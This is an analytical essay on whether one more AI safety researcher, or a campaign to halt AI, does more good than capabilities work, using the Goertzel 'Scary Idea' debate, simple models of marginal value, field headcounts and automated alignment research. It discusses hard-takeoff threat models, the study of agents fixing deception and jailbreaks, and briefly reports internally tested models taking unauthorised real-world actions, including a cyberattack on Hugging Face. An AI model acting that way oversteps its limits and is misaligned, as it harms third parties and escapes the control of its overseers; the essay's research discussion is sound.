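# Safety research, capabilities research and campaigns to halt AI: where one more researcher or one more campaign does most good

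## The two questions and the 2010 exchange that posed them

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers try to build machines that can do what people need thought to do, such as translating, proving theorems or planning a project. Most work on making AI systems more capable, while a smaller number work on getting the systems to do what people intend. Some in this smaller group think that a machine more capable than its makers, with goals they did not mean to give it, might do lasting damage before anyone could correct it, and in the worst case might cause human extinction. Others in the field find this unlikely.

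Anyone who takes the danger of AI even half seriously has two choices to make. The first is whether to work on safety or capabilities research, if they have the training for either. The second is whether to campaign for AI research to stop, or to leave the total amount of research alone and try to change what researchers work on. The first choice doesn't settle the second, because a person can give up one kind of research without wanting everyone else to give it up too.

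### What one more person adds

Both choices depend on marginal value, the difference one more unit of effort (a person, a dollar, a computer chip) makes given what others already do. Average value, by contrast, is the total that everyone produces divided by the number of people producing it.

Suppose a restaurant with ten cooks and one dishwasher serves 200 meals a night, an average of 20 per cook, and the owner can afford one more employee. The stoves are already full, so an eleventh cook would add perhaps 2 meals, while a second dishwasher would keep clean plates coming and add 15. Cooking is still the more important job in the sense that a restaurant without cooks serves nothing, but the owner is only choosing between one more cook and one more dishwasher.

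If V(n) is the total value that n people produce, the average value is V(n)/n and the marginal value of the next person is V(n+1) − V(n). Economists say returns are diminishing when the marginal value shrinks as n grows, as it does for the cooks.

If few people do a kind of work, it deserves a closer look, but that alone doesn't justify adding someone. The restaurant also has no ice sculptor, and hiring one would not help it serve more meals. Someone still has to show that the work can succeed and that success would matter.

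### Two kinds of research, five ways to respond

Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply, such as a training method that produces a system better at mathematics from the same number of chips. Safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent catastrophic harm from them. One example is a test that detects when a system gives an answer despite having evidence that it is false. Alignment research is the part of safety research concerned with what systems aim at. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes it as the technical project of making an AI system act reliably in line with the values of one or more people.

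Under the main definitions, research counts as capabilities research because of its effect and as safety research because of its purpose, so one project can be both. Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to sell and may also make it safer.

Someone who worries about where capabilities research is heading can favour any of five responses, which differ in who would have to act and what they would have to do. In the table, "frontier" means at or near the highest capability that any AI model has reached.

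| Response | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Moving people, money or attention toward some lines of research and away from others, without trying to shrink the total | A foundation pays for doctoral posts in safety research |
| Abstaining | Refusing to do capabilities work oneself | An engineer turns down a job training larger models |
| Pacing | Slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up | Companies agree on a limit to the computing power they add each year |
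| Pause | A stop with a stated length or a stated condition for resuming | For six months nobody trains a model above a certain size |
| Halt | An open-ended stop to frontier AI research or training | A treaty bans frontier training and sets no end date |

Of these options, people most often confuse abstaining and halting. An engineer who abstains removes one person from capabilities research and needs nobody's permission. A halt stops everyone's capabilities research, including that of people who think the worry is nonsense, so it requires either their agreement or some way to compel them. Steering and abstaining often happen together, since a researcher who moves from capabilities to safety does both. A pause becomes a halt if nobody can meet the condition for resuming.

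### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

On 29 October 2010 Ben Goertzel published a blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He was working on OpenCog, an open-source attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can handle roughly the range of problems people can. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small non-profit that studied how to make such a machine safe. Goertzel recounts in the full text, available on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) site, that the Singularity Institute had helped to fund OpenCog in 2008, that he had for a time held the title of its Director of Research, and that he was still one of its advisors. He wrote the post because readers who had absorbed the institute's views had responded to an earlier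 post about OpenCog by telling him they hoped the project would fail, so that it would not kill everybody.

The Scary Idea, in Goertzel's wording, is that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end of the human race. This is a much stronger claim than that AGI carries some risk of extinction, which Goertzel accepted. He complained that he had found no clear statement of the argument anywhere, and pieced one together from four claims:

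- Of all the minds that could exist, very few would be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into having little respect for people.
- Once AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely: the machine improves itself over and over, its intelligence rises massively, and people have little hope of stopping it.
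- Unless the takeoff starts from a provably friendly design, it will probably produce a machine that does not respect humanity's right to exist.

Goertzel granted that the conclusion follows from the premises. He found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible and the other premises much less so. He thought human values had changed many times and were fairly robust. He considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely before some system had clearly shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGI.

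He concluded that anyone who fully accepts the Scary Idea "should not work on practical AGI projects" or publish papers on the theory of how to build AGI, and should instead look for a design that one can prove safe in advance. In the table's terms, this combines abstaining with steering. On its face, the advice applies only to the believer's own work.

A general rule against building advanced AI before someone has proved it safe would ask a great deal of everyone else. The rule is nominally a pause, because it states a condition for resuming, but it would amount to a halt if no one could meet that condition. Goertzel strongly doubted that anyone could prove a realistic AGI design safe, partly because he thought "safe" and "friendly" were too vague to turn into a precise goal, and partly because he expected any practical general intelligence to be somewhat unpredictable by nature.

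His own plan was to build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study how they behave, and use the results to work out a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity would then decide what to do next, and he listed a pause as one option. He thought avoiding AGI altogether was an extremely bad idea, since people die every day of diseases that advanced AI could help cure. He also thought it wouldn't happen, because humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

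On that last point the institute's leadership came to agree with him. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, began by setting out what the two agreed on. Both thought that AGI was a potential threat to humanity's survival (an existential risk) and that people were "unlikely to voluntarily halt technological progress". They gave no evidence for this forecast, and it leaves open whether governments could impose a halt on people who did not want one. Still, Muehlhauser's position shows that someone could run an organisation devoted to the danger without expecting AI research to stop.

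### The replies on LessWrong

Users of LessWrong, a forum with close ties to the institute, discussed the post at length. One commenter tried to show by arithmetic that even a doubter like Goertzel should stop developing AI. The commenter assigned a value of 0 to stopping to work on safety theory, 1 to successful AI development and −1,000,000 to the end of humanity. If development carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, its expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about −9,999. If Goertzel gave the Scary Idea only a 1% chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 0.01%, and the expected value would still be about −99.

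The numbers are necessarily invented, and other commenters saw in them a version of Pascal's wager, in which a large enough imagined loss outweighs any improbability. Another reply in the thread objected that the calculation assumes delay lowers the chance of a dangerous AGI, which would need checking. Scoring "stop" as zero also assumes that the danger disappears when the person stops. That would be true if everyone stopped, but the person the calculation addresses can only stop their own work. If other developers carry on, most of the danger remains, and the person should count only the part their own work would have added.

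The short exchange that separated the two questions followed a remark that AI was very hard, that building a computer able to do what a mouse does would take a long time and harm nobody, and that the field was nowhere near the point where anyone's current research needed to be shut down. A commenter replied by appealing to marginal utility, which here means the benefit of adding one more researcher. Many people were working on AI, machine learning and computational psychology, the commenter said, but nobody was working on "preference theory", a formal account of what people's goals are once they have reflected on them. The commenter asked whether a researcher with the background for either would do the world more good by joining the first group or by working on preference theory.

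"Nobody" was an exaggeration even then. Goertzel mentions in his post two proposals for getting human values into a machine, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute and one of his own. The argument still holds, because it only requires the field to be small, but it depends on the date. By 2024, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, an approach that defines values in terms of human preferences dominated both the theory and the practice of alignment. The field has grown so much that a new count is needed to tell whether it is still short of people.

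A commenter answered the marginal-utility comment with "Maybe that's true, but that's a separate point." The commenter tentatively thought it was a good idea to work on preference theory so that it would be ready when AI caught up. "Let's campaign against anybody doing AI research" seemed less useful and less likely to be effective. These are separate objections, since a campaign could succeed and do little good, or pursue something valuable and fail. The commenter gave no argument for either objection, although someone else in the thread warned that pushing for a ban would make enemies of the AI researchers best placed to reduce the risk.

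Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter argued that taking more care over whether an AGI will be friendly makes a friendly one more likely, but also slows its builders down, which makes theirs less likely to be the AGI that matters. The commenter wrote that nobody had a good estimate of either effect, whereas astronomers have a fair idea of how many asteroids there are and how they move. The commenter concluded that the risk of solving AGI before friendliness means that more people should work on friendliness, "not that less people should work on AGI".

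That conclusion assumes that friendliness is the simpler of the two problems, which the commenter admitted having no evidence for. If it is simpler, a modest number of extra people might finish the safety work in time, and there is little reason to slow work on AGI. If it is harder, extra people may not be enough, and slowing AGI work becomes a second way to get friendliness solved first. The case for more safety researchers holds either way, provided they can make progress at all.

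The claim about where one more researcher does most good compares two jobs for one person, assuming everyone else carries on as before. The claim about campaigning compares two uses of political effort, and depends on how companies, governments and other researchers would respond. Either can be true without the other. Safety research may be badly short of people even if a campaign to stop AI would achieve nothing, which is roughly the position of the commenter who called the two claims separate points. If safety research is short of people and governments are ready to act, both claims hold. If safety is so hard that another researcher adds almost nothing, the career argument fails, but the argument for a halt may get stronger because delay would be one of the few things left to try. One commenter argued similarly in reply to Goertzel that anyone who thinks a proof of friendliness is probably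 impossible should not be working on AGI at all. If Goertzel was right about the risk, a campaign to stop AI would do harm by delaying the cures he hoped for. The case for one more safety researcher would be weaker but would still stand, because he too regarded the ethics of AGI as a very important problem.

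## Why one more safety researcher may be worth more than one more capabilities researcher

The LessWrong commenter who recommended preference theory in 2010 was comparing a crowded field with a nearly empty one. To get from that comparison to a career choice, the argument needs four premises:

- People put much less effort into safety research than into capabilities research.
- Both fields have diminishing returns.
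- How AI turns out depends on the balance between the two kinds of research.
- The person choosing would be about equally good at either.

A version of the argument works without the premise about balance. Someone who thinks capabilities research does a lot of good may object to that premise, because it treats the research as harmful.

### If both kinds of research do good

Suppose Goertzel was right that advanced AI would help cure diseases, so that more capabilities research is a good thing. Let s be the number of safety researchers and c the number of capabilities researchers, and write the total value of their work as

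V = A log s + B log c

The logarithms express diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers in a field always adds the same value, whether the field grows from 100 people to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000, and A and B set how much a doubling is worth in each field. One more safety researcher adds about A/s, and one more capabilities researcher adds about B/c. Safety is therefore the better choice whenever A/B is greater than s/c.

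If there are 600 safety researchers (close to a published estimate for 2025) and 30,000 capabilities researchers (a round number for illustration), then s/c is 1/50. Doubling the capabilities field would have to be worth more than 50 times as much as doubling the safety field before the next person should go into capabilities. Someone who thinks it is worth ten times as much, already quite a strong view, should still want the next person to go into safety.

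Personal fit can change the answer. If A and B are equal, a person has to be more than 50 times as productive in capabilities research as in safety research to do more good there, and few people are. If B is ten times A, being more than five times as productive is enough, which could easily be true of an engineer who has spent a decade training large models and has never worked on safety.

### If the balance decides the outcome

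People who fear a catastrophe usually have a different picture in mind, in which capabilities research brings the danger closer and safety research prepares for it. A simple way to write this is

P = a + b log(s/c)

where P is the chance of a good outcome, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the balance affects that chance. One more safety researcher raises P by about b/s, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about b/c. Dividing the first amount by the second gives c/s, the number of extra capabilities researchers that one extra safety researcher offsets. In the example c/s is 50. If 50 people join capabilities and one joins safety, both fields grow by one part in 600 and the ratio stays exactly where it was.

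The offset of 50 doesn't depend on the constant b, so it doesn't show whether either career matters much. Estimating that requires a guess at b. If each doubling of s/c adds five percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, b is 0.05/ln 2, or about 0.072. One more safety researcher then raises the chance by about 1 in 8,300, and one more capabilities researcher lowers it by about 1 in 416,000. If a doubling adds only a twentieth of a percentage point, both effects are a hundred times smaller.

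The formula can't hold for every ratio, because the logarithm can take the probability below 0 or above 1. With no safety researchers, it gives a probability of minus infinity. But the offset doesn't depend on the logarithm. If P is any smoothly increasing function F of s/c, with slope F′, one more safety researcher adds about F′/c to P and one more capabilities researcher subtracts about F′ × s/c². Dividing the first by the second again gives c/s.

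So the result assumes that only the ratio matters, which is easy to doubt. Safety might be the harder problem, so doubling the effort on it might help less than doubling capabilities effort hurts. If it helps a tenth as much, the offset falls from 50 to 5. If extra safety work achieves nothing, the offset is zero however small the field is. The difficulty of safety matters at least as much as an accurate headcount, and counting researchers doesn't measure it.

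Many researchers do some of both. A person who adds s′ to safety and c′ to capabilities changes log(s/c) by about s′/s − c′/c, which is positive when their own ratio of safety to capabilities work, s′/c′, is greater than the field's, s/c. If the field's ratio is 1 to 50, even someone who spends one day in ten on safety and the other nine on capabilities shifts the balance towards safety, compared with doing no AI research at all. If they worked on safety full time, they would shift it about twelve times as far.

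Similar arithmetic applies to someone who wants to gain skills in a capabilities job before moving into safety. A year in that job does a fiftieth as much harm as a year of safety research does good, so the main drawback is the delay. A capabilities job therefore looks like a reasonable way to train for someone who can't yet get a safety post. But this calculation leaves out the risk that the person could come to share their colleagues' view that the danger is exaggerated and never move into safety.

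### Carey's threshold

The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey has proposed a model in which the outcome switches from bad to good at a threshold instead of improving gradually. Each researcher contributes some amount to safety and some amount to capabilities, and s and c are the totals across all researchers. The outcome is good if s > c/k, for some constant k, and bad otherwise. If k is 20, for example, a good outcome requires more than one unit of safety research for every 20 units of capabilities research.

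Carey concludes that a researcher has a positive impact if the ratio of safety to capabilities in their work is higher than the average for the rest of the world. For example, if only 3% of the world's AI effort went into safety, a project that was half safety and half capabilities would help. He thinks some people should still be nervous, such as technical researchers drawn to dangerous schemes outside the current paradigm, or forecasters whose work on AI timelines uncovers what drives AI progress and starts a wider trend. But he thinks the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about helping capabilities and a bit more about how much they contribute to safety.

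Adding a person's work raises s/c, the ratio of safety to capabilities work, exactly when their own ratio is above it, just as a new mark raises a pupil's average only if it is above the average. If safety gets 3% of the effort and capabilities gets the rest, s/c is 3/97, or about 0.03. A project split evenly between the two has a ratio of 1, so it raises s/c.

With a sharp line, though, one more person has a value in this model only if nobody knows where the line is. If k is 20 and there are 30,000 capabilities researchers, the world needs more than 1,500 safety researchers, so adding a 601st changes nothing. Carey introduces uncertainty by spreading his beliefs about how much capabilities research AGI will take evenly over a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling within some range is equally likely to contain the answer. The safety research needed is that amount divided by k. Within the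 range, he says, a linear increase in s/c produces a linear increase in the chance of safe AGI.

This step doesn't follow as it stands. With k fixed and the two fields growing in proportion, the required ratio is 1/k however much research AGI takes, so the uncertainty that matters is about k. If every value of 1/k in some range is equally likely, the chance of success rises linearly with s/c, as Carey says. If beliefs about 1/k are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, it rises with log(s/c), as in the earlier formula. His rule about who helps holds in both cases, and so does the offset of c/s, but returns diminish at different rates as the safety field grows. If capabilities effort stays constant, the 6,001st safety researcher adds as much as the 601st in the linear case, but only a tenth as much in the logarithmic case.

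One person who replied to Carey denied that the race was symmetric. They argued that even with 100 safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, the capabilities researchers might kill everyone before the safety researchers had a workable plan. In Carey's terms, this puts k below 1/100. Anyone sure of that should expect one more safety researcher to do almost no good at anything near today's ratio, and should be more interested in slowing capabilities.

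Another reply suggested comparing a person's work with everything the world will contribute over time, giving more weight to the futures in which that work is likely to matter. Those may be futures in which the world only just solves alignment after shifting heavily toward safety. If safety ends up with a fifth of all effort, the minimum ratio of safety to capabilities work rises from 1:50 to 1:4. The researcher who spends one day in ten on safety, a ratio of 1:9, would then be doing harm.

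### How many people work on safety

The figure of 600 comes from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 300 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety. The 2025 estimate was about 600, with another 500 or so in policy, governance and advocacy.

To get these numbers, McAleese listed 70 technical safety organisations, 67 of them still active, and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. He calls each estimate an intuitive guess. The estimates for the active organisations add up to 604 people. The larger entries included the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, the AI company Anthropic with 40 and Google DeepMind with 30. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 15.

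Several readers thought this estimate was too low. One pointed out that McAleese's estimates for past years had consistently risen since his 2022 post, which suggested that his earlier counts had missed people, and calculated that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low. McAleese replied that the new list covered more organisations and that he had also changed his method. He now assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the figures for early years. Because of these two changes, the rise from 300 to 600 may not reflect a real doubling in three years. His fitted curve shows growth of 21% a year.

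Other readers were surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. McAleese had included only teams working full time on safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and accepted that he could be missing many people who work on safety some of the time. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, listed as having 10 people, estimated the true number at 18. He also thought the list missed many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. Some staff at the listed organisations don't work on safety, which would make the total too high, but he expected the omissions to have a larger effect.

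Extrapolating the field's 21% growth to 2026 gives roughly 730 people by McAleese's method, or between 1,100 and 1,450 if the reader's correction is right.

Capabilities researchers are harder to count, because the total depends on whether it includes chip designers, people who build products on existing models, and academics whose results the companies use. Carey's 3% would mean about 32 units of capabilities effort for each unit of safety effort, while other guesses are nearer ten to one. The table shows how many capabilities researchers one more safety researcher offsets, for a few assumed sizes of the two fields.

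| | 6,000 in capabilities | 30,000 in capabilities | 100,000 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in safety | 10 | 50 | 167 |
| 1,200 in safety | 5 | 25 | 83 |

Doubling the safety count halves the offset, but even with the smallest number in the table, one more safety researcher is worth much more than one more capabilities researcher. The offset may also be growing. One of McAleese's readers estimated from staffing figures that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40% a year. If both fields kept growing at their estimated rates, an offset of 50 would rise to between 72 and 104 in five years.

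### Computing power and money

Headcounts don't measure how much computing power researchers use. Anthropic published figures on its own use in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), safety research took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out.

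If the ratio model applied to chips as well as people, moving one chip's worth of computing into safety would offset about 16 chips' worth of other research if safety's share is 6%, or about 7 if it is 12%. Both figures are smaller than the 50 in the example with people, but they come from one week at one company with an unusually strong public commitment to safety.

Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it leaves out work that improves both capabilities and safety, as well as the computing power that runs its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses. The company also says that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share doesn't measure its total effort on safety. That is a fair point, and it also limits what anyone can infer about marginal value, since safety researchers with 6% of the chips might badly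 need more or might already have all they can use. Anthropic has an interest in the result and chose both the week and the definition, though its exclusions make the share look smaller. It says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Safety research may soon be shorter of people than of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the foundation Coefficient Giving had granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety non-profit with ten people on McAleese's list. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. That sum covers all causes, so safety would get only part of it.

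In late November, after Anthropic had gone public, Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) asked how badly a crash in AI companies' value would hurt safety funding. Chen suspected that the big donors held much of their wealth in AI. One respondent mentioned Claude's estimate of a 10% chance of a drastic fall within two years, and thought the chance was if anything higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. A researcher who relies on this money should still worry, since their salary could disappear while the risk from AI was only delayed.

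### When one more person adds little

A common way to estimate the value of a safety career is to divide the whole field's chance of success by the number of people in it, but this presumably overstates what one more person adds. If 1,000 researchers together have a 10% chance of preventing a disaster, the average is 0.01 percentage points each. Half as many people would presumably have more than half the chance, so the thousandth person adds less than the average. If halving the field would cut its chance from 10% to 8%, and returns are logarithmic, one more person adds about 0.003 percentage points. That is less than a third of the average, though still a lot if the disaster is human extinction.

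Very small fields can behave in the opposite way. Suppose a project needs 20 people and achieves nothing with 19. The twentieth recruit then appears to account for the whole project, and the first 19 for none of it. A newcomer who doesn't know how many others have already signed up has about a 1 in 20 chance of completing the team, so in expectation they contribute a twentieth of the project. Such a threshold doesn't weaken the case for joining as long as other people keep arriving, but it does if the field is stuck far below the size it needs.

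Nobody knows what size that is. McAleese compared AI safety with the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, which he put at about 2,000 researchers, and the Human Genome Project, at about 3,000, and suggested that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. His examples ranged from the law of gravitation, with one person, to the Apollo programme, with about 400,000. He got the figures from ChatGPT with web search. The vaccine and genome projects also had clear goals, and they are famous because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a few thousand people try something and fail.

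A more practical worry is that safety research could be short of something other than new researchers, such as people to supervise them. Suppose 100 experienced researchers can each supervise five beginners. A 501st beginner would then learn and produce little, while a 101st supervisor would make room for five more people. Beginners do complain that supervised places are hard to get. Where this is true, a senior capabilities researcher who moves to safety and can train others is worth several juniors.

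Peter Favaloro, who made grants for technical safety at Open Philanthropy (the former name of Coefficient Giving), wrote that a shortage of grantmaking staff had limited its spending in this area for a year or two. But when the foundation looked for projects it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent ones ready to fund. In 2025 it invited more proposals in *A Call for AI Safety Research*. If good proposals are scarce, a person who can come up with one is worth a great deal, and much more than someone who needs to be given a project.

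Researchers outside the big companies can run short of computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits on the lab's model-training service to people studying the safety of models whose weights anyone can download. If a group has more experiments than it can pay to run, such a grant may help it more than another researcher would.

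Talent is uneven as well. Imagine ten researchers, one of whom produces 91 useful results while the others produce one each. The average is 10, but nine times out of ten a new recruit would produce one. Before entering the field, a person may have little idea which kind they are, so they should expect the average. After a couple of years they will know more, and some should leave. If the outcome depends on the balance between safety and capabilities research, this unevenness doesn't make capabilities research look better, because even a mediocre safety researcher improves that balance and capabilities work worsens it. The unevenness does matter when choosing between safety research and alternatives such as policy work or medicine. A safety researcher's contribution is also smaller if somebody nearly as good would have taken the same job, or if their work speeds up AI as a side effect.

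### What a person adds when AI agents do the research

All these calculations are based on people doing the research, which is less true every month. According to IT之家, Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). According to Globaia's summary, the doubling applies to well-specified tasks and is relative to the company's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and it attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most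 of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

How this changes the value of one more human researcher depends on whether the agents need humans to direct them. Suppose agents add the work of 5,400 people to that of 600 human safety researchers, and the work of 30,000 people to that of 30,000 human capabilities researchers. If the agents work alone, a new safety researcher adds one part in 6,000 to the field instead of one part in 600, and offsets only 10 capabilities researchers instead of 50. But if each safety researcher directs agents that do the work of nine people, a newcomer adds the work of ten, which is again one part in 600. If each capabilities researcher also directs agents that do the work of one person, the offset returns to 50.

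AI agents seem to need little direction for some kinds of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks, in which a user talks a model out of its safeguards. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the model's scores on public tests of the failure, and tried again. It also had to keep the model's general abilities largely intact.

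The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had not optimised for, in simulated conversations that probed the model over many turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same tests, but their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results.

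Eight hours is a short time for a problem on which a researcher might normally spend months, so the result doesn't show that the agents beat people at their best. But if agents can find better methods than an experienced researcher develops in a working day, they can already take over some of the work a new safety researcher would do. The study came from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its products can make AI safe, though other people can check the result against public tests.

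These ten failures are easy for agents because someone had already built the tests. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a human judge may not notice an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now measure common failures.

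In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes between running experiments, doing conceptual research on what alignment should aim at and how to measure it, and directly making a particular system more aligned. He thinks experiments are the most obvious fit for current AI. By this division, the agents in Chen's study mixed experiments with direct work, and people had already done the conceptual research for them.

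Judging which safety research is worth doing may be harder to automate than judging a training method. An agent can score a training method on a public test, but nobody can score a proposal for new research until the work is done, and perhaps not even then.

Suppose agents produce 100 pairs of proposals and someone has to pick the better one from each pair. If an experienced researcher would pick correctly 75 times and the best model 60 times, the researcher would make 15 more correct choices. A good judge is therefore worth more as agents produce more proposals, until the judge has no time to review more. The advantage disappears if models learn to judge as well as people.

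Capabilities research still needs people too. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, the speedup at Anthropic came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But it is much easier to measure whether a model has become better at coding than whether it has become trustworthy. If agents are best at problems with a clear score, they will probably speed up capabilities research more than conceptual safety research, which will then fall further behind even if nobody changes jobs.

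A newcomer who plans to spend a career tuning models against existing safety tests will be doing work that AI agents can already do. A newcomer who can turn a vague worry into a good test may add far more than the old headcounts suggest, because many agents can then work on the problem. Agents would work just as hard on a bad test, so someone has to be able to tell good tests from bad ones.

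## Who would do the job otherwise, and whether to take it at an AI company

The calculations so far add one person to the field for everyone who takes a job. This can overstate the difference that person makes, because an employer that doesn't get its first choice often hires someone else. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a particular person did not.

Suppose an AI company is filling a capabilities post. Its first choice would produce 100 units of work a year and the runner-up 95, so the company loses only 5 units if the first choice turns the job down. Now suppose a safety group wants the same person, who would also produce 100 units there. The group's runner-up would produce 40, but there is an even chance that the group would leave the post empty instead of hiring the runner-up. Without its first choice the group can expect 20 units, so the person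 adds 80 by taking the job.

Someone who would produce q adds q − pr, where r is the runner-up's output and p is the chance that the employer would otherwise hire the runner-up. In the ratio model's main example, one extra safety researcher offset 50 extra capabilities researchers. Here the safety job adds 0.8 of a researcher and the capabilities job adds 0.05, so the offset rises from 50 to 800. If the safety researcher were the easier one to replace and these two figures were swapped, the offset would fall to about 3.

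The example assumes that each employer has one post to fill and can identify its best candidates. It also assumes that the runner-up would otherwise do nothing that affects AI, and that the two candidates differ only in how much they produce.

### Where the runner-up comes from

A rich AI company might hire everyone who is good enough. The runner-up would then already work there, so the company would lose the full 100 units if someone refused a job. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the company hires this way should expect it to lose 14.5 units if they refuse, nearly three times as much as in the example.

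The textbook model of supply and demand gives an answer in between. When one person withdraws from a labour market, pay rises slightly, which attracts other people and leads employers to hire a little less. If a 1% rise in pay makes employers cut hiring by d% and draws in s% more workers, the withdrawal reduces total employment by d/(d + s) of a person. With d = 0.5 and s = 1, that is a third of a person. Both numbers are guesses, but d would have to be very small compared with s for a refusal to make as little difference as it does in the example.

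In safety research, a beginner who gets one of the scarce supervised places seems mostly to keep another beginner out, but people who can design the kind of project that Open Philanthropy struggled to find are probably hard to replace.

The effect of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up would otherwise do. If the safety group's runner-up would leave another safety job where they produce 30 units, hiring them gains the field only 10, so the first choice adds 95 units instead of 80. Displacement can also make refusing a capabilities job look worse. If the company's runner-up currently works on safety, the company loses 5 units from the refusal, but the safety field loses a researcher. That researcher's old employer will then look for a replacement, who may leave another vacancy, and so on until someone arrives from outside the field or a post stays empty. The person who refused can't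 know where this chain of vacancies ends.

The runner-up for a job may also care less about safety. This matters most at companies that build frontier models, where staff may have to decide whether to report a worrying result or object to a launch.

### Safety work inside an AI company

People worried about AI disagree about whether to take even a safety job at an AI company. The obvious attraction is access to unreleased models, which outsiders can't easily study. In the summer of 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. But outsiders can still do a lot of other safety research, including single-chip experiments like those of Chen and colleagues.

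In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024), Remmelt Ellen argued against working on safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen thinks safety researchers there can't catch up with colleagues who keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world, and that their methods also help the company turn models into products. Their findings about dangerous capabilities can give others ideas for building them. Ellen adds that the company can assign safety researchers work they never agreed to do, and fire them if they refuse. Their presence also makes the company look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers and lobby politicians.

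As an example of pressure from above, Ellen mentions hearing third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on the Gemini model. Ellen could not confirm this, but any employer can reassign its staff.

A commenter on Ellen's post replied that if a worried person turned the job down, someone less skilled and less motivated by safety would probably take it. The company would still use its safety team for publicity, "just marginally less effectively", and would have one fewer person who thinks the technology is dangerous. The commenter also thought that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so a few persuasive people who keep warning that AI could kill everyone may convince the rest.

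The first half of this reply is weaker than it seems, because a runner-up who would give the company nearly the same good publicity may also do nearly the same safety research. Replaceability then shrinks both the harm and the good of taking the job, so the decision still depends on which is larger. With an offset of 50, a safety researcher does net harm only if their work and presence help capabilities as much as 50 capabilities researchers would. If safety is hard enough to bring the offset down to 5, a method that makes a chatbot much easier to sell could plausibly help capabilities as much as 5 such researchers would. A famous researcher should be especially careful, because the runner-up might do equally good research without bringing the company as much publicity.

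The argument about beliefs is harder to assess, because beliefs can converge in either direction. Ellen thinks that long hours among well-paid colleagues at a for-profit company make it hard to keep one's own judgment. Public statements in September 2026 showed that at least some senior people at Anthropic were still worried about AI, but worried staff can still keep building it.

### Capabilities jobs taken for skill or influence

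80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, had been listing jobs at AI companies on its job board, including some that were not safety jobs. Ellen complained about titles such as prompt engineer, IT support and senior software engineer. The organisation removed one listing, for a software engineer on a team handling human data, because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original posting had. Benjamin, a staff member who had written the organisation's main article on the subject, replied that working at these companies, even in non-safety roles, can be the best career step for some readers.

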